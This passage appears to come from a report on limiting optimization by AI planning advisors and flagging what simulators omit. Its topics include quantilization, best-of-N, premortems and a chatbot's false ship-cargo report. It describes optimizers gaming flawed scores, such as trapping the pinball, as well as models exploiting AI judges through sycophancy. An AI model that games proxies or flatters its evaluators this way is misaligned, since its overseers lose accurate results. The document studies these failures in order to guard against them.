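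The agency can try to estimate k by scoring past plans in the simulator and comparing the scores with what happened. This works for common, moderate errors but not for rare disasters. Suppose one plan in 10,000 causes a loss of 20,000 points. That alone makes k equal to 2, but the records of 50 floods would almost certainly contain no such plan, so k would appear to be 0. As *Embedded Agency* warns, lowering q can then seem to improve results while the risk rises, until a failure occurs, which may happen suddenly.

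Checking more ordinary plans is an inefficient way to find such errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studied AI judges that score typical outputs correctly but overrate a few rare ones. In tests on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model still exploited the judge after researchers corrected it using the model's ordinary outputs. The problem shrank when they used a model already optimized against the judge to help choose which outputs to check. The agency's experts should likewise spend some of their time checking the plans that the simulator rates highest.

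### When copying or optimizing has the better guarantee

A simulator can also underrate plans. For example, trucks that stop in every village may bring sick people back to town, but a simulator that counts only delivered kits ignores that benefit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which choice has the best guarantee under different limits on these errors. Here k is the average net overestimate under past practice, and c is a limit on the error for any single plan.

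| What the agency knows about the simulator | Choice with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| It never underrates a plan by more than c | Quantilizer | Average simulated score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| It never overrates a plan by more than c | Top-scoring plan or past practice, whichever guarantee is higher | Top score − c, or past average − k |
| Errors have no limit in either direction | Past practice | Past average − k |

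With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's result. A larger c weakens the guarantee because underestimates can offset overestimates in the average. With k = 2 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's guarantee allows a loss of up to 47 points when c = 3, compared with 20 when c = 0.

The second row applies when losses are bounded. If the search finds a plan that scores 90 and the simulator never overrates a plan by more than 15 points, choosing that plan guarantees 75, while past practice guarantees 58. If the limit is 40 points, the top plan guarantees only 50, and copying past practice is safer. No quantilizer between these two extremes guarantees more than the better of the two.

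If there is no limit to the harms or benefits a simulator can miss, an enormous missed harm in one plan could cancel an enormous missed benefit in another. Past practice would look fine on average, but any change in how often the agency uses each plan could make the harm outweigh the benefit. In the relief example, a high-scoring plan might save time by skipping the stops that had helped the sick. So before an agency relies on a quantilizer, it needs some reason to think that its simulator misses mostly harms.

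### Results in simple games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, using recordings of people playing them. In each game, the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted.

| Game | What the designer wanted | What the system had to maximize | What a pure optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Get a car to the finish quickly | Distance to the right at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
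| Hopper | Make a one-legged robot hop far without falling | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points alone | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers did better than the optimizers at the real task in all three games, but they didn't always do better than plain imitation of the recordings. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, while quantilizers with a larger q did barely better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

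Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave the quantilizers a guarantee, since trapping the ball could only reduce the real score. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of past behaviour, from which it learns an approximation of the top fraction. A shortage of data may explain some of the disappointing results. With 380 recordings of Video Pinball, the top 1% was about four games. An agency with records of 50 floods would have five plans in its top 10%, too few to use a smaller q.

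In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tried a similar method in a grid of 25 squares. One square displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, while one, two or four others were worth 0.9. A standard learning method spent nearly all its time on the false square. The quantilizer explored the grid, picked a square at random from those whose displayed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. With four good squares, its real reward averaged 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.01 for the standard method. With one good square, it averaged only 0.05 to 0.38. Individual runs varied widely because a quantilizer that settles on the false square stays on it.

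Good options therefore have to outnumber the flawed ones, but counting plans can be misleading when many share the same flaw. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which many policies all collect their reward from the same false square, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. Similarly, fifty relief plans with different departure times may all cross the missing bridge. Taylor's limit applies to such a group as a whole, so if dispatchers would choose a plan from the group 2% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most 20% of the time. But if the agency fills its collection with near-copies made by the planner's own search, the group's share could be 90% before the quantilizer chooses.

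### Best-of-N and penalties for unusual plans

Developers of language models often use best-of-N sampling, a close relative of quantilization. The model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A planner can do the same with plans drawn from past practice. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. If the hidden harm from plans in past practice averages k, the hidden harm from the chosen plan therefore averages at most Nk, so best-of-10 has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer.

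The quantilizer gets a higher average score than best-of-N under the same limit. With the bell curve above, the best of 10 plans scores 75.4 on average, while a random plan from the top tenth averages 77.5. No method within the limit can average higher than the quantilizer, because it shifts as much probability to the top-scoring plans as the limit allows. But best-of-N is simpler to run and scores only slightly lower.

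*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, real quality changes direction at most once as N grows. In the typical harmful case, it rises and then falls while the score continues to improve. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point, but it needs some answers whose real quality is known. To use it, a relief agency would need past plans with reliable records of how they turned out.

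Another relative subtracts a penalty for departing from past practice. Developers commonly train language models to maximize

average score − β × divergence from the original model,

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution raises the probability of high-scoring outputs gradually, without a sharp cut-off. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates which outputs gain when the score is an output's rank among the original model's outputs. With β = 0.1, only the top 23% become more likely. With β = 0.01 it is the top 5%, and with β = 0.001 the top 1%. On this scale the top output becomes about 1/β times as likely, so a β of 0.1 has nearly the same limit as a q of 0.1.

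That limit disappears if the planner uses raw scores. The penalized solution multiplies a plan's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so one absurd score, like those from the overflow in Feldt's brake simulator, can give a plan nearly all the probability. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) deals with this by capping the scores before reweighting the outputs. A quantilizer avoids the problem because it ignores how far a plan scores above the cut-off.

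A planner can also lose the protection by applying the penalty to individual plans. Carey explains that if the planner gives each plan a bonus for resembling past practice and recommends the one with the highest total, the possible loss is again unlimited, because all the probability goes to one plan.

Staying close to past practice also doesn't help when the error lies within past practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the original distribution has a real value of 0.31. With one flawed score, increasing optimization first raised the real value to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. Another flawed score overrated a fairly common output, and with it even a deliberately limited method reduced the real value to 0.04 while the score rose to 0.87.

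### Measuring distance by where a plan leads

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that allows errors in both directions. It assumes that simulated and real value have a correlation of r under past practice. For a single choice among plans, with both gains measured in standard deviations under past practice,

real gain ≥ (1/r) × [simulated gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

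χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new choices depart from the old ones, and for a quantilizer it equals 1/q − 1. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.9. Choosing from the top half then guarantees a real gain of 0.40 standard deviations, and choosing from the top tenth guarantees 0.50. If r is 0.8, the figure for the top half is 0.25, and the top tenth has no guaranteed gain. The top hundredth has none in either case. An agency would have to estimate r from its records, which may again contain none of the rare disasters.

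For a plan with many steps, the researchers recommend comparing both its individual actions and the situations it leads to with past practice. In one of their tests, a policy controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients, and its score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to normal practice at every step, but over time the patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

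The table shows real performance in three simulated tasks, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic score rewarded average speed, which a policy could raise by blocking the slip roads onto a highway. The pandemic score left out the political cost of some decisions.

| Task | Usual practice | No penalty | Penalty on unusual actions | Penalty on unusual situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
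| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |

Each penalty column shows the best version the researchers tried, judged by real performance, so a hospital that had to set the penalty in advance should expect worse results. Still, in all three tasks, optimizing with no penalty did far worse than usual practice, and penalizing unusual situations did better.

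The evidence for quantilization so far comes from theory and small simulated tasks. There appear to be no published cases of a quantilizer choosing plans in real logistics, medicine or defense. Carey mentions that another group independently developed much the same method in 2017 for planning inside a learned simulator.

### Poor precedents, repeated use and lost performance

Past practice may be bad or may not suit a new crisis, and quantilization helps little in an emergency with no precedent. The limit of 1/q applies to good plans as well as harmful ones. If only one in 1,000 of the dispatchers' usual plans would work in a new kind of flood, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking one that works. The old value of k may also be wrong, since a route that was safe last year now crosses the missing bridge. The agency can add plans that experts write for the new situation,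 but those plans have no track record for estimating k.

Repeated use creates a different problem. If hidden harm averaged 2 points per flood under past practice, it would total 100 over 50 separate floods, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that to 1,000. The ratio is still 10, but it can grow much larger when decisions interact. Suppose using the fuel reserve is harmless unless it happens three days in a row, and dispatchers use it on 1% of days, independently. The chance of three in a row is one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses anew each day could use the reserve 10% of the time, which raises the chance to one in 1,000. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Here the agency can avoid the problem by sampling one plan for all three days, so that the limit of 10 applies to the whole sequence.

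Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), expects limits on optimization in general to reduce performance significantly, and doubts that the added safety would justify that loss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues instead that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because developers can't specify goals perfectly or train systems to satisfy them exactly.

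DeepMind's objection is strongest for products that people use constantly and can correct when they fail, and weaker for an agency that has one chance to evacuate a town. Replacing a plan that scores 90 with one that scores 77.5 also loses less than 12.5 points of real performance, because the optimizer's curse will have inflated the 90. The agency can estimate the real loss by scoring both plans in a second simulator. If the higher-scoring plan keeps its lead there and in other checks, choosing at random from the top tenth probably gives up a better plan.

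### Choosing by lot

If a village receives its kits two days late, telling residents that a computer picked the plan at random is a poor explanation. People may accept a lottery between equally good claims, but some plans scored higher in the simulator than the one the agency used. Officials are also responsible for this particular flood, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee applies to the average over all the plans it might have drawn.

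Everitt and colleagues explain that the lottery helps because a search tends to select the plans that the simulator overrates. If errors were scattered at random among the plans, choosing at random would achieve nothing. The agency could therefore tell the village that it had adopted the rule before the flood to stop a flawed simulator from biasing every decision towards plans it overrates. That is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it doesn't explain why this plan was better for the village than another. This objection seems strong enough to rule out a literal lottery for most single public decisions.

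### Showing several plans instead

An advisor can keep much of the benefit by drawing several plans from the top fraction and letting a person choose. The person may know about the bridge and can give the village an actual reason for the choice.

Showing the person several plans to choose from loosens the guarantee. If the advisor shows five, any given plan has five chances to appear, so the person's choice can make it up to 5/q times as likely as under past practice. With five plans from the top tenth, the limit is 50 instead of 10. The advisor can restore it to 10 by drawing the five from the top half. Asking for new draws until one looks attractive has the same effect as showing more plans, so the advisor should count those draws too. The limit is for the worst case, in which people are drawn to the plans with hidden flaws. Someone with local knowledge will often do better than that, but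 someone who just picks the plan with the highest score will not.

The plans should differ in what they depend on. Five versions of the northern route are little better than one, so the advisor could group similar plans and show one from each group.

The planner should also state how unusual each plan is, in terms the agency can check. For example, it could report that of 200 past plans, 30 sent most trucks by the northern road, and 2 sent them at night. These counts show how common the plan is. They also show that night driving is the part with little precedent, which a single similarity score would hide.

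The advisor can still show the plan that scored 90, separately from the five. On the bell curve used here, only about one in 740 past plans would score that high, and the search may have found a plan dispatchers would never have proposed. If the agency picks that plan, the quantilizer's guarantee no longer applies, and the agency needs other evidence for it, such as results from a second simulator or a trial with a few trucks.

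## Reporting what the simulator leaves out

The relief agency's simulator doesn't include the bridge on the northern road, so searching can't reveal that a flood has washed it away. Someone who knows the road has to point out that the plan needs the bridge, and the advisor has to pass that on with its recommendation. The loss of the bridge is an unmodeled contingency, an event or mechanism that could change the outcome but that the simulator does not represent.

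### Why the other methods miss the bridge

Robust optimization can't protect the plan, because the simulator has no input for the bridge, so there is no range to widen. Pessimism doesn't help either if 100 trucks crossed the bridge while it was standing, because the northern road then has many records and gets only a small penalty.

A quantilizer does a little better, because it also limits harms that nobody has identified. But it limits them only relative to past practice, and the dispatchers made their plans when the bridge was open. Any of the three methods may happen to pick another route, but the agency can't learn from any of them that the northern road depends on a bridge.

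In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean the world inside a simulation, where all the model's assumptions hold. Nobody in model-land can describe a "Big Surprise", their term for something that the simulation can't mimic and that turns out to matter. Their examples include the economic models that many central banks use. These had no financial sector, so a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 may well have been impossible in them. They also doubt that modellers can solve the problem by adding each missing mechanism after it has caused trouble, since the next surprise will probably come from somewhere else.

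### Listing what the plan takes for granted

The best-developed method for finding such gaps comes from RAND, a research institute that has long worked for the US military. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a procedure for checking a plan that already exists:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find those that could fail during the period the plan covers.
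3. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, including assertions that look like facts. For example, "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is a judgment because it rests on indirect measurement. The relief agency's population figures are also judgments if they come from a ten-year-old census.

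People rarely write down their most important assumptions. When the RAND team studied a draft of the US Army's future fighting doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the draft and eight implicit. The report prints a sample of nine, and the team thought only the implicit ones in it were arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter. To find implicit assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for choices in the plan and ask what would have to be true for each choice to be right. For example, sending twelve trucks up the northern road is right only if trucks can get through.

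An AI advisor can draft part of the list by going through the simulator. Every input that stays fixed in every simulated run is an assumption, and so is every relationship the simulator learned from past data and applies to the present flood. Drivers, engineers and local officials have to supply the rest. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends showing outsiders the list with a note that these are all the assumptions the planners could think of. Outsiders often add something that seems obvious to them, and Dewar says some of the most critical assumptions turn up this way.

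The agency needs a new list of assumptions for each recommended plan. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. The new plan depends on equipment arriving on time and on stable interest rates, neither of which mattered before. A planner that searches widely may come up with a night convoy that no dispatcher would have proposed, and an old list would omit headlights, tired drivers and curfews.

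### Finding the assumptions that matter

Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and "vulnerable" if a plausible event could overturn it within the planning period. The assumptions that are both deserve the most attention. A ten-day relief plan might produce a table like this:

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable within ten days? |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks can cross the northern bridge | Yes, half the villages have no other road | Yes, the river is rising |
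| The fuel depot stays open | Yes, the trucks would stop on day three | Hardly, it stands on high ground and has its own generator |
| Village populations match the census | No, drivers can move kits between villages | Yes, families are already leaving |

An analyst can check the middle column by making each assumption false in the simulator. This may require a crude addition, such as a switch that closes the northern road on day three. If closing the road lowers the plan's score from 90 to 45, the plan depends heavily on the road staying open. If another plan's score falls only from 80 to 75, that plan is a possible alternative.

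Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, in which an analyst runs one plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions, without giving them probabilities, and marks the runs in which the plan fails. A search algorithm then looks for a short description of those runs. Suppose the relief plan fails in 800 of 10,000 runs, and 600 of the failures occur when the river is above four metres and fewer than ten trucks are working. If 750 runs meet both conditions, the plan fails in 80% of them and in only about 2% of the others. The agency then knows to watch the river level and the number of working trucks, and it can change the plan and run the test again.

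Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less water than planned went back into the ground. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* lists another application, a search for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would hold up in many possible futures.

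Robust decision making describes the conditions in which a plan fails so that people can respond, whereas robust optimization computes the plan with the best worst-case outcome. Both methods can vary only what the simulator contains. If nobody has added a variable for whether the bridge is closed, the bridge will be open in all 10,000 runs.

Judging which assumptions are vulnerable takes imagination, but people tend to extrapolate from today. The RAND team asked a panel of 16 military officers and analysts to suppose that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing the Army's new purpose. The questions showed what the panel thought might have changed and would matter. One panelist asked whether the United Nations now had enough military strength to enforce its decisions. A relief agency could ask its field officers to imagine that they had been out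 of contact for ten days, and to say what they would want to know before guessing whether the plan had worked.

### Signposts and hedges

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues admit that such signposts are difficult to find. One assumption in the Army study was that the United States would remain the main keeper of world order. A UN intervention in one conflict would count against that assumption but wouldn't settle the matter, and the team couldn't find any single event that would. In defense, an enemy that knows which signs a commander is watching can also imitate or hide them.

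Dewar and colleagues retell an example from a book by Peter Schwartz. In the 1980s, the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union, and a political thaw could end that agreement and flood the market with cheap gas. Shell's planners worked out who would lead such a thaw. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, so Aganbegyan's move to Moscow in 1985 as Gorbachev's adviser was a clear sign of a thaw.

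A signpost also has to appear early enough for people to act on it. If hired boats take two days to arrive, six hours' warning from a gauge at the bridge is too late to call them. The agency needs an earlier signpost, such as a gauge far upstream or a three-day rain forecast, and someone to check it every morning.

Dewar illustrates the two kinds of action with the example of a car that has been giving trouble before an important dinner. Taking it to a garage is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour in advance to lend another car is a hedging action. On the northern road, limiting trucks to ten tonnes is a shaping action that might help the bridge survive, while storing kits on the far bank is a hedging action that prepares for its loss.

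Whether a hedge is worthwhile depends on how likely the agency is to need it. Suppose that losing the bridge would lower the plan's score by 40 points, or by 10 if boats were on standby, and that keeping boats on standby lowers it by 1 point. The boats save 30 points if the bridge is lost, so they are worth having if the chance of losing it is above 1 in 30. To decide, the agency only needs to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below 1 in 30, not estimate it exactly.

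There is little direct evidence that the procedure prevents surprises. Dewar says this is hard to measure and points instead to cases in which it turned up assumptions that startled the planners. For example, in 2000 one manufacturing company took for granted in its plans that the economy would keep booming. The market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn, but Dewar thinks it was less surprised than it would have been without the procedure. Dewar is the procedure's main developer and chose the examples, so they show that it can find such assumptions, but not how often it misses them.

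### Imagining that the plan has failed

People may know about a weakness and keep quiet because the director likes the plan. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) suggests a way to draw out these concerns. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been read, and the project manager uses them to improve the plan.

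One of Klein's examples concerns software that helps plan military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The algorithm may have worked well on the developers' own machines, so a test there would not have exposed the problem.

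Klein also cites a 1989 experiment on imagining that an event has already happened. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who did this gave about 30% more reasons for the event, but that the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein therefore overstates the result when he says it shows that people get 30% better at correctly identifying causes.

The few later experiments are more useful. Collins describes one by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), in which 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Each team had 45 minutes and used either ordinary brainstorming or a premortem. The researchers had based the task on a real project and knew which serious risks its planners had missed. The premortem teams were better at finding those risks. They also listed more risks that an expert panel, rating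 the lists independently, considered both creative and plausible. This is the closest available test of whether a premortem can find unmodeled contingencies, but it covers only one scenario.

*Improving Planning*, a thesis, tested the premortem on 52 US Army cadets who planned and carried out six field exercises in teams. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls and got stuck on one idea less often than teams that used the standard military review, without taking longer. Compared with imagining the worst case, a premortem produced more reasons for failure in an experiment with 82 people, but there was no significant difference in one with 72.

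Premortems also make people less sure of a plan. Collins summarizes an experiment with 178 students in which a premortem reduced confidence in a pandemic lockdown plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. That helps only if people were too confident to begin with, as a team probably is after spending a week watching an advisor's plan score well in simulation.

The team should hold the premortem before seeing the advisor's list of assumptions. Otherwise people may only comment on what is already there. They do need to see the full plan, including its timing, because a reason such as "the drivers fell asleep" occurs to people only if they know the convoy leaves at midnight.

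### Putting a number on what nobody listed

Even a careful list will be incomplete, so the advisor's failure estimate needs an allowance for whatever is missing from it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to add one. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives only the chance if its reasoning is sound. The full probability is

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound).

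The vertical bar means "given that". Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure, so the chance that the report's argument is wrong matters far more than the quality of its arithmetic.

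For the relief agency, "unsound" can mean that something happens which is neither in the simulator nor on the list of assumptions. Suppose the agency reviews 40 earlier plans and finds that 6 of them met such an event. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance for the next plan as

(6 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 1/6.

The rule starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the track record. Its estimate is never zero, so an agency with no surprises in 40 plans would use 1/42, or about 2.4%.

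The agency also needs the chance of failure when a surprise occurs. If 2 of the 6 surprised plans failed, the same rule gives 3/8, or roughly 40%. The simulator puts the chance of failure without a surprise at 3%. The overall figure is therefore

0.03 × 5/6 + 0.40 × 1/6 = 0.025 + 0.067 = 0.092.

An advisor that reports 3% is describing only the floods in which nothing unlisted happens. The honest figure is about 9%.

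That figure is rough. With 6 surprises in 40 plans, the true rate of surprises could easily be between 7% and 29%, which would put the overall chance of failure between about 6% and 14%. The 40% is even less certain because it comes from only those six cases. The calculation also assumes that the next flood resembles the earlier ones and that the agency recorded its surprises honestly. If the simulator's 3% came from how often real plans failed, it already includes some surprises, and the agency would be counting those twice. Even so, a range of 6% to 14% is a better guide than a precise 3%.

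The split also shows where more work would help. If the planner searches harder and cuts the modelled risk from 3% to 1%, the total falls only from 9.2% to 7.5%. Keeping four spare trucks and a cash reserve might instead halve the chance of failure after a surprise, from 40% to 20%. That would cut the total to 5.8% without anyone having to predict the surprise.

Accounting for what the simulator leaves out can also change which plan to choose. A simpler plan might fail 6% of the time in the simulator and only 15% of the time after a surprise, because each village has two delivery routes. Its total failure risk is 0.05 + 0.025, or 7.5%. The simpler plan is probably the safer of the two, even though it looks twice as risky in the simulator.

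An agency with no such records can estimate the chance of a sound analysis by breaking it into parts. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. If experts give these a 99%, 90% and 98% chance of being sound, multiplying them gives about 87% for the whole analysis. The same 3% and 40% then give a total of about 8%. People tend to overlook calculation errors. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which 1 to 2% of hospital drug doses were wrong, although staff had every reason to be careful. They suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. At that rate, a chain of 1,000 independent steps has a 63% chance of at least one mistake, though many mistakes would be harmless.

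When an analysis gives a plan a very low chance of failure, doubt about the analysis raises the overall estimate, because almost any alternative figure is higher. This matters for high-stakes plans, which usually reach a decision-maker with a low estimated chance of failure. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate. For example, a plan that fails 70% of the time in the simulator might do better if something happens that the simulator doesn't model.

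Thompson and Smith distinguish tasks in which people can compare many forecasts with outcomes, such as weather forecasting, from tasks that allow only one or a few attempts, such as forecasting the climate in 2100. Counting surprises works for the first kind, but for the second they recommend expert judgement about how the model relates to reality. They cite the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, whose climate models in 2013 produced a range for global temperature in 2100 that contained 90% of the simulated results. The panel's experts, who had worked on the models themselves, gave the real temperature only about a two-thirds chance of falling in that range, so the chance of it falling outside rose from 10% to about a third.

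Sometimes the simulator has nothing useful to add. Thompson and Smith advise the START Network, a group of humanitarian organizations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and where to send it. They found that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, early enough to act on. They expect forecasts for some other hazards and regions to contain almost no information, and in those cases would tell the network to rely on other evidence. They call it "a nonsense" to use a misleading forecast because it is the best available.

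### AI in military planning

Military planners had rules about assumptions long before they had AI. *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), a US joint doctrine manual, allows an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners may not assume away an enemy's capabilities. They have to keep trying to replace assumptions with facts, and they prepare alternative plans, called branches, in case an assumption proves false. A subordinate headquarters can treat its superior's assumptions as true unless evidence contradicts them, but should challenge any that look unrealistic.

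These rules work for assumptions that a staff officer makes deliberately. Software adds others, such as a default fuel consumption rate or a missing bridge, and these don't appear in the plan's list unless someone looks for them.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that aims for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to the strike itself. The best-known such system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone video. Palantir now supplies a version that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and track targets. NATO bought it in 2025 for its operational command.

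The evidence on Maven is mixed and mostly concerns targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the work of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is the corps's own and measures speed and staffing. Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Both sets of figures are two years old, and image recognition has improved since, but the drop in snow still shows how an overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance in particular conditions.

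Thunderforge is closer to the kind of advisor discussed here. In 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to build it, first for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Its AI agents are meant to help staff draft campaign plans and test them in simulations and war games. There appears to be no public evaluation of whether it improves plans, or of how it reports what its simulations omit.

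In the US Air Force's DASH trials, software and people propose courses of action for the same air-battle problems. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said that in one trial the software produced ten options in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all the software's options were viable, and the faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In a later trial the Air Force judged 97% of the best software's options to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people working without it.

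That is a large improvement, but the 97% comes from the best of several tools, so some of its lead may be luck, as the optimizer's curse describes. The judges also rated each option against the trial's own scenario, so an option couldn't lose marks for ignoring something the scenario left out. The trials therefore provide little evidence about unmodeled contingencies.

Former Pentagon reviewers writing for the Atlantic Council say they used premortems on a couple of dozen US joint concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007 and learned something new every time. Staff could run one on an AI-generated course of action in less than an hour, which is little time if the software has saved them a day.

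### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, during the war with Iran. As Schuler retells CNN's account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

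The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

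CNN relied on four unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, so the details may change.

This case shows what can happen when a claim is passed on without its source or its uncertainty. It involved an intelligence report rather than a plan chosen by an optimizer, so it isn't evidence about whether AI planners exploit their simulators. The chatbot's answer began as one system's guess from indirect evidence, much like the count of Iraqi tanks. By the time it reached the people preparing the boarding, it looked like an established finding. If the report had included one more line, "A chatbot inferred the cargo from the manifest and intercepts, and no one has checked it," someone might have checked before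 the aircraft took off.

A planner would have made the problem worse. It would have taken the report as an input and compared ways of intercepting the ship, and every simulated outcome would have included a nuclear cargo. Testing the chosen plan in a second simulator would not have helped, because both would have started from the same false report. An advisor therefore needs to record where each important input came from, who checked it and when, and to show this beside any plan that depends on it.

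Old information can do similar damage. Air Force Times reports that a strike in the Iran war hit a school. According to people briefed on preliminary findings, US Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first day of the campaign, but these accounts don't establish that it caused the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Verifying intelligence is much harder when its date and any warnings about it are in a different file from the coordinates.

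Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable. But CNN reports that organizations use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

### Unread lists, unlistable events and blame

Long lists of caveats tend to go unread. If an advisor attaches 200 of them to every plan, a commander with ten minutes will skip them all, including the one about the bridge. Dewar and colleagues faced this problem and remark that 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many. They rank each assumption by its importance multiplied by the chance that it will fail, and drop the lowest. In the Army study, they narrowed 23 assumptions to four, which they examined in detail.

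An advisor can put the three or four riskiest assumptions next to the recommendation, each with its signpost and hedge, and keep the full list where staff can search it. But Dewar and colleagues warn against cutting assumptions too early. For decades, the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe would have seemed an obvious one to cut. A person with authority should therefore approve the short list, and the advisor should not show only the assumptions that make its plan look good. Even a short warning may not change what people do, since they often rely too heavily on automated advice.

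Dewar concedes that planners can't hope to identify every way a plan might fail. But many damaging surprises are unknown only to the people writing the plan. A member of the air-campaign team knew about the laptops, and the district engineer knows about the bridge. Asking those people leaves fewer surprises. The formula from Ord and colleagues accounts for the rest, and general reserves protect against them without anyone having to identify them. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent analysis reduces the chance that every argument for a plan is flawed, though it can never eliminate that chance.

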